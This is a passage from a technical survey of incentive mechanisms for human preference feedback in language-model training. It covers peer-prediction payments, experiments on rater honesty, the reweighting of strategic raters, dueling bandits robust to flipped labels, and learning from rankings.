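Reading takes time, so peer payments have to make it more profitable than guessing. In a coin-toss example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two people each gain a point if their reports match and lose one if they don't. Someone who makes no effort has an even chance of matching the other person's report, so their expected score is zero.

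The same payment can be expensive for preference data. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so one who read the answers would have averaged about 0.45 points per comparison. If reading takes three minutes and the contractor values that time at 50 cents, each point must be worth at least $1.11 to make reading worthwhile. A base fee of $1.11 would ensure that nobody loses money, but careful contractors would then average $1.61 per comparison and guessers $1.11. If agreement were only 55%, each point would have to be worth at least $5. Paying for effort is therefore most expensive on the close or subjective questions where careful reading may matter most.

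A platform may not know in advance how much it must pay workers to make an effort. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) proposes paying workers for agreeing with their peers and adjusting the payment as successive workers respond. In its model, workers earn the most in an equilibrium where they make an effort if the burden is below a certain threshold, and report honestly.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan apply this kind of analysis to RLHF. In their model, an annotator chooses how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about preferences mirror those behind reward models. They set three goals for a payment scheme: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. As the names suggest, these concern equilibria in which annotators answer without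 looking, the incentive to be honest, and the incentive to work. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it can meet all three goals, so it is still a research plan with no established guarantee.

### Laboratory tests of peer payments

In the first controlled experiment on peer prediction, *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) found that the method made people less honest. The researchers recruited more than 3,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a game about Halloween. In the game, a group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears in proportions that depend on the type of house. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays the children based on all their claims. Most participants played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to each other,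 but they saw a summary of the others' past claims.

Gao and colleagues describe one payment rule of this kind, in which a player's reward depends on one other player's claim.

| | Peer claims M&M's | Peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here and pays an average of $0.91, but there is another equilibrium in which everybody always claims M&M's and gets $1.50. When the researchers used rules like this, most players ended up coordinating on a claim unrelated to their sweets. Other rules removed this kind of equilibrium or made it pay less than honesty. Players then stopped coordinating on a single claim, but they did not become honest. In a separate group without peer payments, most players consistently told the truth.

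Peer payments had little chance to help in this experiment. Lehmann notes that players had many rounds to learn to coordinate and that the payoffs were easy to work out. Telling the truth also took no effort, because players only had to report a sweet they had already seen. Gao and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion, warning that peer payments may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. The repeated rounds may have mattered particularly, since the theory behind many of these payments assumes that each rater follows one fixed strategy. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) points out that this assumption rules out learning.

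*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) tested peer payments on a task where finding the truth took effort. Raters are told what share of people is expected to answer yes. Those who answer yes earn money if the actual share is higher, and those who answer no earn money if it is lower. With a stake of $10, an expected share of 26% and an actual share of 35%, each rater who answered yes earns 90 cents and each who answered no loses 90 cents.

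In the first experiment, participants could complete a tedious task to get information about the correct answer, or skip it and guess. Paying for accuracy raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting achieved nearly two-thirds of that increase without using the correct answers. In a second study, more people admitted to breaking pandemic health guidelines under peer betting than under a flat fee. Nobody could check those answers, but people are more likely to hide such behaviour than to invent it, so peer betting probably made the answers more honest.

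The two sets of results are compatible. A flat fee may be enough when people already have the information, and peer payments can then give them a reason to lie. But if getting the information takes work, a flat fee gives them no reason to do it. Comparing two long answers is closer to this second situation, though contractors who work on the same project for months also resemble the players in *Trick or Treat*, because they have time to learn what pays. None of these experiments tested payments for ranking language-model answers.

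The evidence for the Bayesian truth serum is harder to interpret because most studies told participants that honesty would maximise their earnings without explaining the formula. These studies therefore tested whether people believed the claim. Making the claim often worked. In one experiment Lehmann describes, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, compared with 47% among those told that honesty would maximise their earnings. When the money was real, people donated 44%. Lehmann warns that the claim may be false, because honesty maximises earnings only if other people are honest too, and that participants may stop trusting such instructions if researchers overuse them.

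The Kendall tau mechanism is much easier to explain, since it pays raters for every pair they order the same way as their peers. A contractor who hears that explanation might reasonably start trying to predict the majority. Finding out whether people who understand the rule report honestly requires an experiment, because the proofs cannot settle it.

### Raters who want to steer the result

Lehmann's review assumes that respondents care only about the payment, not about how their answers are used. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead model raters who care only about how the trained system behaves. A rater with both motives expects to earn less from a peer payment by lying, but will still lie if the effect on the system is worth more to them than the lost money.

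On the five-rater panel, a rater who buries A loses 16 points. At 5 cents a point, that is 80 cents, a trivial loss for someone who works for the company behind B. To deter a rater who would gain $100 from B winning, each point would have to be worth more than $6.25. The honest panel scores 96 points in total, so the developer would pay over $600 for five rankings of four answers. Collusion also reduces the penalty for lying. If both of B's supporters report B, C, D, A, each scores 6 instead of 2, because their false reports agree.

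Raters can sometimes steer the result without penalty. A rater who perceives B as slightly better but wants A to win can report A, B, C, D, and on this panel the false report earns a bonus of four points. Unlike a VCG charge, the payment depends only on how a report compares with other reports, not on whether it changes the winner.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers need incentives, sampling methods and aggregation rules that all resist manipulation, and suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate. A developer could use peer payments to encourage careful reading and a more robust rule to limit how much one rater can change the result. Voters on a public leaderboard such as Arena are unpaid, so the operators can't adjust payments, but they can still change how much each voter's reports count.

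## Reweighting strategic raters over time

A platform can reward raters for accuracy with influence instead of money. It gives each rater a weight, takes a weighted average of their reports, and adjusts the weights as it learns whose reports were accurate. Unlike peer payments, this method needs an outside check on the reports after each round.

### Learning from expert advice

The method comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of online learning in which the "experts" may be good or bad. In each round, every rater reports a probability, such as a 70% chance that answer A is better than answer B. The learner combines the reports into one prediction, sees the outcome, and reduces the weights of raters whose reports were far from it.

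The learner doesn't know in advance which rater is best, so its regret measures what that ignorance costs:

regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best single rater in hindsight

Here the loss is the squared error between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A turns out better and 0 if B does. If the learner's total loss over 100 rounds is 30 and the best rater's is 20, the regret is the difference, 10, or 0.1 per round. A good learner's total regret can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

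### Hao and Duan's mechanism

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply this method to raters who compare language-model answers. Each round, which might last a week, has three stages:

1. The model writes a batch of answer pairs, and every rater reports the probability that the first answer in each pair is better.
2. The developer averages the reports by weight and trains the model on the result, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.
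3. Customers use the new model, the developer learns from their experience which answer in each pair was better, and the weights change.

Every rater starts with a weight of 1. The update is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error in the round)

where α is a step size that controls how harshly the developer treats errors. Weights never rise, but an accurate rater's weight falls more slowly, so that rater's share of the total grows.

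Squared error makes an honest probability the best report. Suppose a rater believes A will turn out better with probability b, and reports r. The expected squared error is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The rater can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r = b. A rater who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 after an honest report and 0.30 after reporting 100%. Absolute error would reward exaggeration, because the same rater would expect an error of 0.42 after an honest report and 0.30 after reporting 100%.

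The table shows two raters over two rounds, with one pair per round and α = 0.4. A turns out better in the first round and B in the second.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: probability for A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Squared error (A was better) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.984 | 0.856 | |
| Round 2: probability for A | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| Squared error (B was better) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
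| Weight after round 2 | 0.949 | 0.733 | |

Rater 1 now has 56% of the total weight. The developer's total loss is 0.35 and rater 1's is 0.13, so the regret is 0.22. Plain averaging would have given a similar regret, 0.23, because two rounds are too few for the weights to matter much.

### What the regret bound guarantees

For N raters and T rounds, Hao and Duan set the step size to

α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T)

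and prove that, if raters are honest,

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2)

The total grows with the square root of T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. With five raters and 100 rounds, α is about 0.12 and the bound is 27. This guarantee is weak because a developer who ignored the raters and always predicted 50% would lose only 25. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 269, or 0.027 per round, which would be useful, but at one round a week that would take almost two centuries.

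Plain averaging can do much worse. Hao and Duan consider a panel where one rater is always right and the others are wrong enough to spoil the average in every round. For example, if four of five raters always give 100% to the worse answer, the average gives the better one only 20%. The squared error is 0.64 in every round, while the best rater's is zero, so the regret is 64 after 100 rounds and 6,400 after 10,000. This regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T.

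This is a worst case, and an average of raters' reports can also be more accurate than every individual rater. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) simulated 50 experts over 2,500 rounds. Every algorithm that averaged the experts' predictions did better than the best single expert, because the average of all 50 was close to the ideal prediction. On a panel like that, moving most of the weight to one rater would make the predictions worse.

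Hao and Duan's two papers differ on the median. The 2024 paper claims that the median isn't truthful, because raters will all converge on a common report that may match nobody's belief. This follows from its assumption that only a rater whose report is the median gets any weight, so each rater wants to report what the others report. Hao and Duan's 2026 extension acknowledges the classic result that the median is strategyproof for raters with single-peaked preferences. It formally claims only that the median has linear regret even when everyone is honest, since the median never learns to follow the best rater, but its conclusion still lists the median as untruthful. The median discourages lying by raters who want the result to be close to their own view, but it may not discourage lying by raters who want the platform to pick them.

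### A rater's weight and a rater's influence

Hao and Duan's proof that raters will be honest assumes that each rater wants to maximise the sum of their weights over all rounds. But a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight. As Freeman and colleagues point out, doubling everyone's weight wouldn't change anyone's influence.

Under the same update rule, honesty is no longer always best for a rater who wants a larger share of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues give an example with five raters and α = 0.4, in which one rater believes there is a 50% chance that A is better and the other four report 0%. The first rater's best report is about 56%. If A turns out better, the other four lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the first rater keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The first rater therefore benefits from a report that is more accurate in that case,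 even though it is less accurate in the other. In this example, exaggerating raises the rater's expected share only from 22.82% to 22.85%.

Freeman and colleagues fix this by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (rater's loss − weighted average loss))

Here η is the step size. The shares always add up to 1, so they don't need rescaling. The rule works like a bet in which each rater stakes a fraction η of their share on being more accurate than the average. In the two-rater example, this rule would give rater 1 a share of 53.2% after the first round, compared with 53.5% under Hao and Duan's rule.

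Honesty is optimal because a rater's new share falls linearly as their own loss rises, so minimising expected loss also maximises expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes restricting algorithms to such linear updates as a simple way to keep experts honest. Hao and Duan (2026) prove that Hedge, a standard algorithm that shrinks weights exponentially, does not keep raters honest even if they care only about their raw weights. Under Hedge with a step size of 0.4, a rater whose true belief is 70% would do best to report about 74%.

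Freeman and colleagues' regret bound is 2√(T ln N), slightly lower than Hao and Duan's. They also tested the rule on probabilities people gave in a public contest covering 267 American football games in each of two seasons. Given the same forecasts, the rule had almost the same regret as the standard update. Hedge did better, as theory predicts, because with squared error and honest reports its regret need not grow with the number of rounds. The contestants weren't competing for influence over these algorithms, so the test shows how much accuracy the rule loses, but not whether it makes people more honest.

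Small misreports may be tolerable. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a result that, under a standard algorithm, experts never benefit from misreporting by more than a distance of order 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would reduce that distance to a tenth.

Freeman and colleagues' guarantee covers raters who care only about their share in the next round. A rater who plans further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting now, although in their example the gain is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. For such raters they propose ELF-X, which holds a lottery for each past round, with better odds for more accurate raters. It then follows the rater who has won most often. They prove that honesty is optimal under ELF-X, but they don't prove that its regret per round vanishes, and it did worse than their main rule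 on the football data. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies how to get both properties at once.

### Raters who care about the model

Hao and Duan describe raters who want to pull the result towards their own preferences, and assume that they do this by accumulating weight. But a rater who cares about the trained model may be willing to give up some weight to influence the current round. In the earlier example of five equally weighted raters, one who believed 70% could pull the average closer to that figure by reporting 100%. With α = 0.12, this lie reduces the rater's expected weight by about 1%. The step size shrinks as T grows, so with 10,000 planned rounds the reduction is only about 0.1%. In the final round there is no penalty, since no later weight counts.

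The mechanism also rewards raters for predicting what customers will prefer, which may differ from what the raters prefer. Hao and Duan assume that a rater's preference is also their belief about the outcome. A rater who likes B but knows that 80% of customers like A would earn the most weight by reporting 80% for A. This may suit a developer who wants to please customers, but the reports would not record the raters' own preferences.

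Checking those predictions may be hard because customers who see only one answer can't reveal whether they would have preferred the other. A developer could show them both answers, but it would then have preference data from the customers and less need for raters.

### Simulations with random preferences

Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation used pairs of Reddit post summaries, but randomly generated both the raters' preferences and the outcomes. One test tracked the weights of five raters over 100 rounds of 50 pairs, and the more accurate raters ended up with more weight. Another test measured regret with 100 raters. The mechanism's regret per round fell towards zero, while the regret from using the mean or the median did not.

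Purely random numbers would not produce this result. If preferences were uniform and unrelated to the outcomes, the squared error per pair would be about 0.25 for the average of 100 reports and about 0.33 for a single rater, so averaging would beat every rater over many rounds. The simulation must have made some raters more accurate than others, but the paper doesn't explain how. The results therefore illustrate the theorem but are little evidence about real raters.

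### The 2026 extension

The extension moves to questions with factual answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is in use. Road sensors or transmission records can settle these questions later, so the outside check is more realistic than in the 2024 paper. But raters now report beliefs about facts rather than preferences in the usual sense.

In a new simulation, one rater's reports were within 10 percentage points of the truth, and the other four raters' reports were off by 45 to 85 points. After 500 rounds, the accurate rater had over 90% of the weight. This was an easy test because the other four did about as badly as, or worse than, someone who always reports 50%.

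Hao and Duan also consider a platform that can consult only one rater per round. It picks a rater with probability equal to their share of the total weight, then updates only that rater's weight. A minimum weight gives every rater some chance of being picked. After 2,500 rounds of a simulation with the same kinds of rater, the platform was picking the accurate one nearly 80% of the time.

They claim that regret still grows only as √T in this setting, but the proof appears to contain a mistake. One step replaces 1/N with 2β/N, where β sets the minimum weight, on the grounds that β is at most one half. The step is valid only if β is at least one half, but the theorem makes β shrink as T grows. Freeman and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which grows as T^(2/3), for the same kind of problem. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 would cut the average regret about tenfold under the claimed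 bound and less than fivefold under the proven one.

Errors in the outside check change what raters should report. If the check records the wrong outcome with probability e, the best report for a rater who believes P is

(1 − 2e)P + e

With e = 10%, a rater who believes the probability is 80% should report 74%. The bound on average regret rises by 2e, or 0.2, which is close to the loss of 0.25 a developer would incur by always predicting 50%. The result also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If customers favoured long answers, raters would gain weight by predicting that bias, and the mechanism would train it into the model.

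A good rater who joins late can also take a long time to gain influence. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer overtakes an established rater, in expected weight, within

ln(ratio of their weights) / (α × difference in squared error)

rounds. They describe this as quick. With five raters and 500 planned rounds, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has an average squared error 0.1 lower could need about 430 rounds.

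The extension's experiment on real data used about 500,000 WiFi transmissions. The raters were the dataset's radio users, whose estimates of the probability that each channel was busy had different noise levels and biases to model sensing of varying quality. Hao and Duan combined the estimates in several ways and used the results to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer "busy" or "idle". They ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. Their mechanism had the highest win rate, which is the share of questions that the trained model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong. This measure ignores questions that the original got right and the trained model got wrong, so a model with a high win rate could still be less accurate overall. The raters' beliefs came from an existing dataset, not from people competing for influence, so the experiment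 can't show whether people would report honestly to gain influence.

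## Online learning from comparisons and rankings

Hao and Duan's mechanism needs an outside check of which raters were accurate. Without one, a learner has only the raters' comparisons, but it can still choose which items to compare next. For example, a company with ten versions of a chatbot could show each visitor answers from two versions and record which answer the visitor prefers. Visitors who see two poor versions get worse answers, so the company wants to find the best version while showing the others as little as possible.

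### Picking two items and observing one winner

Researchers call this problem a dueling bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner picks one option per round and observes its payoff. In a dueling bandit, it picks two items and observes only which one wins. If P(i, j) is the probability that item i wins against item j, then Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against a fixed item k as

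regret = Σ ½ [P(k, x) + P(k, y) − 1]

where x and y are the items the learner picks in a round, and the sum runs over all rounds.

The usual choice for k is the Condorcet winner, an item that beats each of the others more than half the time. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time. Comparing B with C then gives a regret of 0.2, comparing A with B gives 0.05, and comparing A with itself gives zero. A learner that has found the best item can keep comparing it with itself, although it learns nothing more by doing so.

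Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try the other items to rule them out. Over T rounds, the regret of any good algorithm grows at least in proportion to Σ (log T) / Δ, summed over the other items, where Δ is how far the best item's win rate against each one exceeds 50%. In the example, Δ is 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, so B adds three times as much regret as C. Each comparison of A with B adds less regret than one of A with C, but the learner needs about nine times as many to be sure which item is better.

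A simple algorithm compares the remaining items in rotation and drops any item that clearly loses to another more than half the time. Saha and Gaillard prove that its regret exceeds the minimum by a factor of about K, the number of items. They get closer to the minimum by running two ordinary bandit learners. Each learner picks one of the two items to compare and incurs a loss when the other's item wins. The expected dueling regret equals the average of the two learners' expected regrets.

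Each learner's opponent changes as it learns, so an algorithm designed for fixed odds may fail. Saha and Gaillard therefore use one that works whether or not the odds change. Its regret is of order (K log T) / Δ, using the smallest Δ, if preferences are fixed and a Condorcet winner exists, and of order √(KT) if preferences change arbitrarily.

### Choosing a benchmark when majorities form a cycle

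A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Researchers then need another definition of the best choice.

| Benchmark | Definition | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | The item that beats each rival more than half the time | None |
| Borda winner | The item with the highest average win rate against its rivals | A, with 60% (C has 50% and B has 40%) |
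| Von Neumann winner | A lottery over items that wins at least half the time, on average, against any item | A 20%, B 20%, C 60% |

Borda regret in a round is the best item's average win rate minus the mean of the two chosen items' average win rates. Picking C twice therefore gives a regret of 0.1, even though C has the highest probability in the von Neumann lottery.

The Borda winner also depends on which rivals are present. If a developer added three near-copies of C, B would become the Borda winner with 52%, because B usually beats C. In the von Neumann lottery, C and its copies would share C's 60%.

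A learner can approach the von Neumann lottery without calculating it. If its regret against every fixed item grows more slowly than the number of rounds, no item can keep beating its picks more than half the time. The proportions of its picks must then approach the lottery's. Saha and Gaillard's pair of learners meets this condition, since their √(KT) bound does not require a Condorcet winner.

### Learning when an adversary flips some answers

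So far the recorded winner has been the rater's honest choice. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add an adversary who sees both items and the honest choice, then decides whether to reverse it. The adversary can reverse up to C choices over T rounds.

In each round of this model, the learner receives a new context, such as a user's prompt, and picks two answers to it. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the probability that it wins depends on the difference between the two rewards. Regret is twice the best answer's reward minus the sum of the two chosen answers' rewards.

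Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the feature weights θ from past comparisons, giving some comparisons less influence than others.
2. Pick the two answers with the highest total estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them.
3. Record the label, which may be false.
4. Calculate how much influence this comparison will have on future estimates.

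To estimate θ, the learner solves

λθ + Σ w [σ(φ·θ) − o] φ = 0

Here φ is the difference between the two answers' features, σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, and o is 1 if the record shows a win for the first answer and 0 otherwise. The term in square brackets is the prediction error for one comparison. The constant λ keeps the estimates small when data are scarce. Each comparison has the weight

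w = min(1, α / u), with u = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

where the matrix V summarises earlier comparisons, and u is large if few of them tested the same differences in features. With α = 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts fully, and one with an uncertainty of 0.5 counts one-fifth as much.

A false label distorts the estimate most where the learner has little other evidence. The weights limit this distortion because w × u is never more than α, so C false labels can shift the estimate by at most αC, measured on the scale set by V. Di and colleagues set α in proportion to 1/C, which keeps the total shift about as small as the ordinary estimation error. But the weights also reduce the influence of honest answers about unfamiliar pairs, which are often the most informative.

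### Why a fixed share of false labels is too much

Di and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ d√T / κ + dC / κ

where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. The terms are equal when C = √T. After 10,000 rounds, 100 flipped labels are therefore enough to double the bound.

If the adversary can flip a fixed share ε of the labels, then C = εT and the second term becomes dεT / κ, so the bound on regret per round never falls below dε / κ. The table gives each contribution to that bound as a multiple of d / κ.

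| Rounds | Ordinary learning | 100 flips in total | 1% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The factor d / κ can be large. It is about 95 with ten features, a logistic σ and reward differences of at most 2. Flipping 5% of labels would then add 4.8 per round to the bound. Regret in a round can't exceed 4, so the guarantee would be useless.

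No algorithm could avoid this problem. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the adversary flips one in six of A's wins. This changes 10% of the labels and makes A and B win equally often. If raters instead prefer B 60% of the time, flipping one in six of B's wins produces the same data. The learner can't tell which item is better, so whatever it does, it will lose at least 0.05 per round in one of the two cases. Random errors do much less harm. Reversing 10% of all labels at random would lower A's win rate only from 60% to 58%, so A would still win more often than B.

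Di and colleagues prove a general lower bound that matches RCDB's guarantee up to constant and logarithmic factors. For the part that depends on C, they consider d items, only one of which has any value. The adversary replaces the results of the first C comparisons involving the valuable item with coin tosses. With 20 items and C = 100, at least ten items would have been compared fewer than 100 times after 500 comparisons. If the valuable item is one of those, the learner has no evidence yet that it is valuable.

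RCDB also requires C as an input. A developer who doesn't know C can set a limit on the number of flips to tolerate, but the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary exceeds it. A limit of √T doesn't change the order of the regret. Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest data can't also guarantee sublinear regret against much larger numbers of flips.

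For the logistic σ used in the Bradley-Terry model, 1/κ grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward. It is about 9.5 if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. A second version of the algorithm removes κ from the term that grows with √T. The term for flipped labels still depends on κ, because the adversary can choose to flip labels on one-sided comparisons, where a false label is most misleading.

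Di and colleagues also tested RCDB on synthetic data under several kinds of attack and reported that it outperformed existing dueling-bandit algorithms. These tests can't show whether a weighted sum of known features describes real raters' preferences well enough for the method to work.

### How a strategic rater differs from the adversary

Like a strategic rater, the adversary sees the pair, knows the honest answer and can choose when to lie. The guarantee holds whatever the raters' motives and however many lie together, provided they flip no more than C labels in total. It also covers exaggeration. A rater who would naturally choose A 60% of the time but always picks it flips 40% of their labels, and these flips count toward C.

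A fixed C poorly describes a rater who keeps lying. If one of 20 raters lies about a fifth of the pairs, 1% of the labels will be false however long the project runs, so the number of false labels keeps growing. A fixed C better suits a single burst of false votes on a leaderboard. By the millionth round, 1,000 flips would add no more to RCDB's regret bound than ordinary learning does, and relatively less after that.

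RCDB limits the damage from lying, but raters can still gain by lying, so it is not strategyproof. Its bound may be too pessimistic, because it allows for an adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible. A rater who only wants the model to mention a certain brand might do much less harm.

The model also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. A sincere minority's answers can therefore look like flipped labels, and protecting against false labels can reduce the minority's influence.

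RCDB's weights depend on the pair, not the rater, so the algorithm can't learn to give less weight to someone who lies repeatedly. The model also doesn't cover steering a leaderboard through the choice of prompts, because this flips no labels.

### When honest rankings hide the best option

Dueling regret usually counts how often an item wins, but a company may care more about how much its users benefit. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only rankings but tries to maximise total utility, a numerical measure of satisfaction. The learner's regret is the total utility of the best fixed option minus the total utility it obtained. Nobody lies in this model, but utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round.

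Suppose a new user arrives each round and ranks two options without error. The table describes two worlds in which the two types of round occur in random order.

| | In 40% of rounds | In 60% of rounds | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A is better by 0.9 | B is better by 0.1 | A is better by 0.3 |
| World 2 | A is better by 0.1 | B is better by 0.9 | B is better by 0.5 |

A comes first in 40% of rankings in both worlds, so no amount of data lets the learner tell them apart. If it picks A 37.5% of the time, its expected regret is 0.1875 per round in either world, and any other proportion increases the regret in one of them. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner's expected regret is therefore at least 18,750 in at least one world.

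In both worlds, B wins 60% of comparisons and is the Condorcet winner, so a dueling-bandit algorithm that chooses B every time has no dueling regret. In World 1, however, users lose 0.3 per round when it does this. The earlier Pell Grants example has the same problem, except that the differences are between users instead of rounds.

Random errors in the rankings don't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model and divide all utilities by a temperature τ, so a higher τ means more noise. For τ = 0.1, they construct two situations in which A comes first in 57% of rankings, but A's average utility is 0.05 below B's in one and 0.03 above it in the other. They prove that, for every τ up to 0.1, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret from rankings by current utility.

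### How slower change makes learning possible

The two worlds are difficult for the learner because the utilities jump unpredictably. If all the rounds in which A is better came first, the learner could follow the latest ranking and would pick the worse option only once, when the order changed.

Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is possible with moderate noise if the total change in utilities grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their algorithm estimates the difference in utility between A and B from the share of recent rankings in which A beats B. With τ = 1, for example, a share of 62% implies a difference of about 0.5. These estimates then go to a standard learning algorithm that takes numerical utilities as input. Using more past rankings reduces the effect of chance, but older rankings may reflect utilities that have since changed.

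This method needs some noise, because a perfectly accurate ranking shows which option is better but not by how much. With little noise (τ = 0.05), A would win more than 99.99% of the time whether it were better by 0.5 or by 0.9. One factor in the bound on estimation error rises from about 14 at τ = 1 to almost 49 million at τ = 0.1. Too much noise is also a problem, because the rankings are then nearly random.

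Even when learning is possible, it can be slow. Suppose the total change in utilities over T rounds grows as √T. Ignoring logarithms, the extra regret from using rankings is of order T^(5/6) if users rank every option and T^(9/10) if they rank only a selection. Running 1,000 times as many rounds would reduce the bound on average regret by a factor of only about three for complete rankings and two for selections.

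### Users who rank by their average experience

Liu and colleagues also consider a returning user who ranks options by their average utility so far. This solves the problem in the two worlds above, because the user would soon consistently rank A first in World 1 and B first in World 2. Averages also change slowly, so the learner can combine many recent rankings even if utilities change quickly. For example, with utilities between −1 and 1, the 1,000th round can move an average by no more than 0.002.

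But a user's memory can also hide a change. Suppose a user tries one of two restaurants each round, then accurately ranks both by average experience. For the first 1,000 rounds, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0, and the platform recommends A. For the next 1,000, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.2, and the platform recommends B. The user's averages are now 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B.

In the last 2,000 rounds, either B improves to 1 and A stays at 0, or A improves to 0.4 and B stays at 0.2. In both cases, the user keeps ranking B first. If A has improved, the ranking won't change until the user has tried A more than 500 more times. A platform that never tries A again would in that case finish 200 behind one that had always recommended A. But if B has improved, trying A 500 times would leave the platform 400 behind one that had always recommended B. If every phase were ten times longer, these losses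 would be ten times larger. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that sublinear regret can be impossible when users rank only by what they have tried.

Their results depend on what the user ranks by, which options the user can judge, and how noisy the rankings are.

| How users rank | When no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret | When their algorithms achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| By current utility | Utilities change quickly and τ is at most 0.1 | τ is constant and total change is sublinear |
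| By average utility of every option | τ is at most about 1/(T log T), ignoring logarithms in the regret | τ is constant |
| By average experience of the options they tried | τ is at most about 1/log T | τ is constant and total change grows more slowly than T^(1/3) |

For users who rank by their own experience, it is still an open question whether slow change is necessary when τ is constant.

The same algorithms apply to games, where each player's utility depends on what the others do. If every player uses a suitable version, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. A dating platform, for instance, could use its users' rankings to look for recommendations with this property, without asking for numerical scores.

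### Routing prompts between language models

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated service that selects language models to answer users. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and generated answers with Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. In each round, the service sampled models to answer a prompt, and a reward model scored the answers. A simulated user then ranked those models by their average scores so far, with random errors.

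Average regret fell over time, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the service quickly approached the performance of the best single model. This is a modest target, since a good router could do better than any single model by sending coding questions to one and story requests to another. The prompts were also random draws from one dataset, so each model's average score should have stabilized. The test therefore doesn't show how well the service would adapt to a user who switched from creative writing to coding, which is one of the situations that motivated it.

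In further simulations with ten options, Liu and colleagues ran the algorithms for 10 million rounds and varied the noise, the rate of change and the number of options ranked. Regret remained sublinear in tests where utilities changed faster than the theory allows for rankings by experience, so the T^(1/3) condition may be stricter than necessary. However, for each setup they reported results only for the settings with the lowest final regret, which a real service couldn't identify in advance. Those settings also estimated utilities from the latest 50,000 to 150,000 rankings, and a person who ranked answers to 20 prompts a day would take almost seven years to provide 50,000.

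## Ranking losses trained on unreliable comparisons

Dueling-bandit algorithms choose what to compare as they learn, whereas a reward model usually learns from a fixed set of rater comparisons. Training adjusts the model to reduce a ranking loss, which is high when the model scores the less preferred answer above the more preferred one. The choice of loss determines how much a wrong label harms the model.

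### What one wrong label does to a reward model

Reward models use the Bradley-Terry probability σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(w) − r(l) is the score of the preferred answer w minus that of the other answer l. Maximum likelihood estimation multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded choices. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, to which each comparison contributes the pairwise logistic loss:

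L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ)

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, minimising this loss amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

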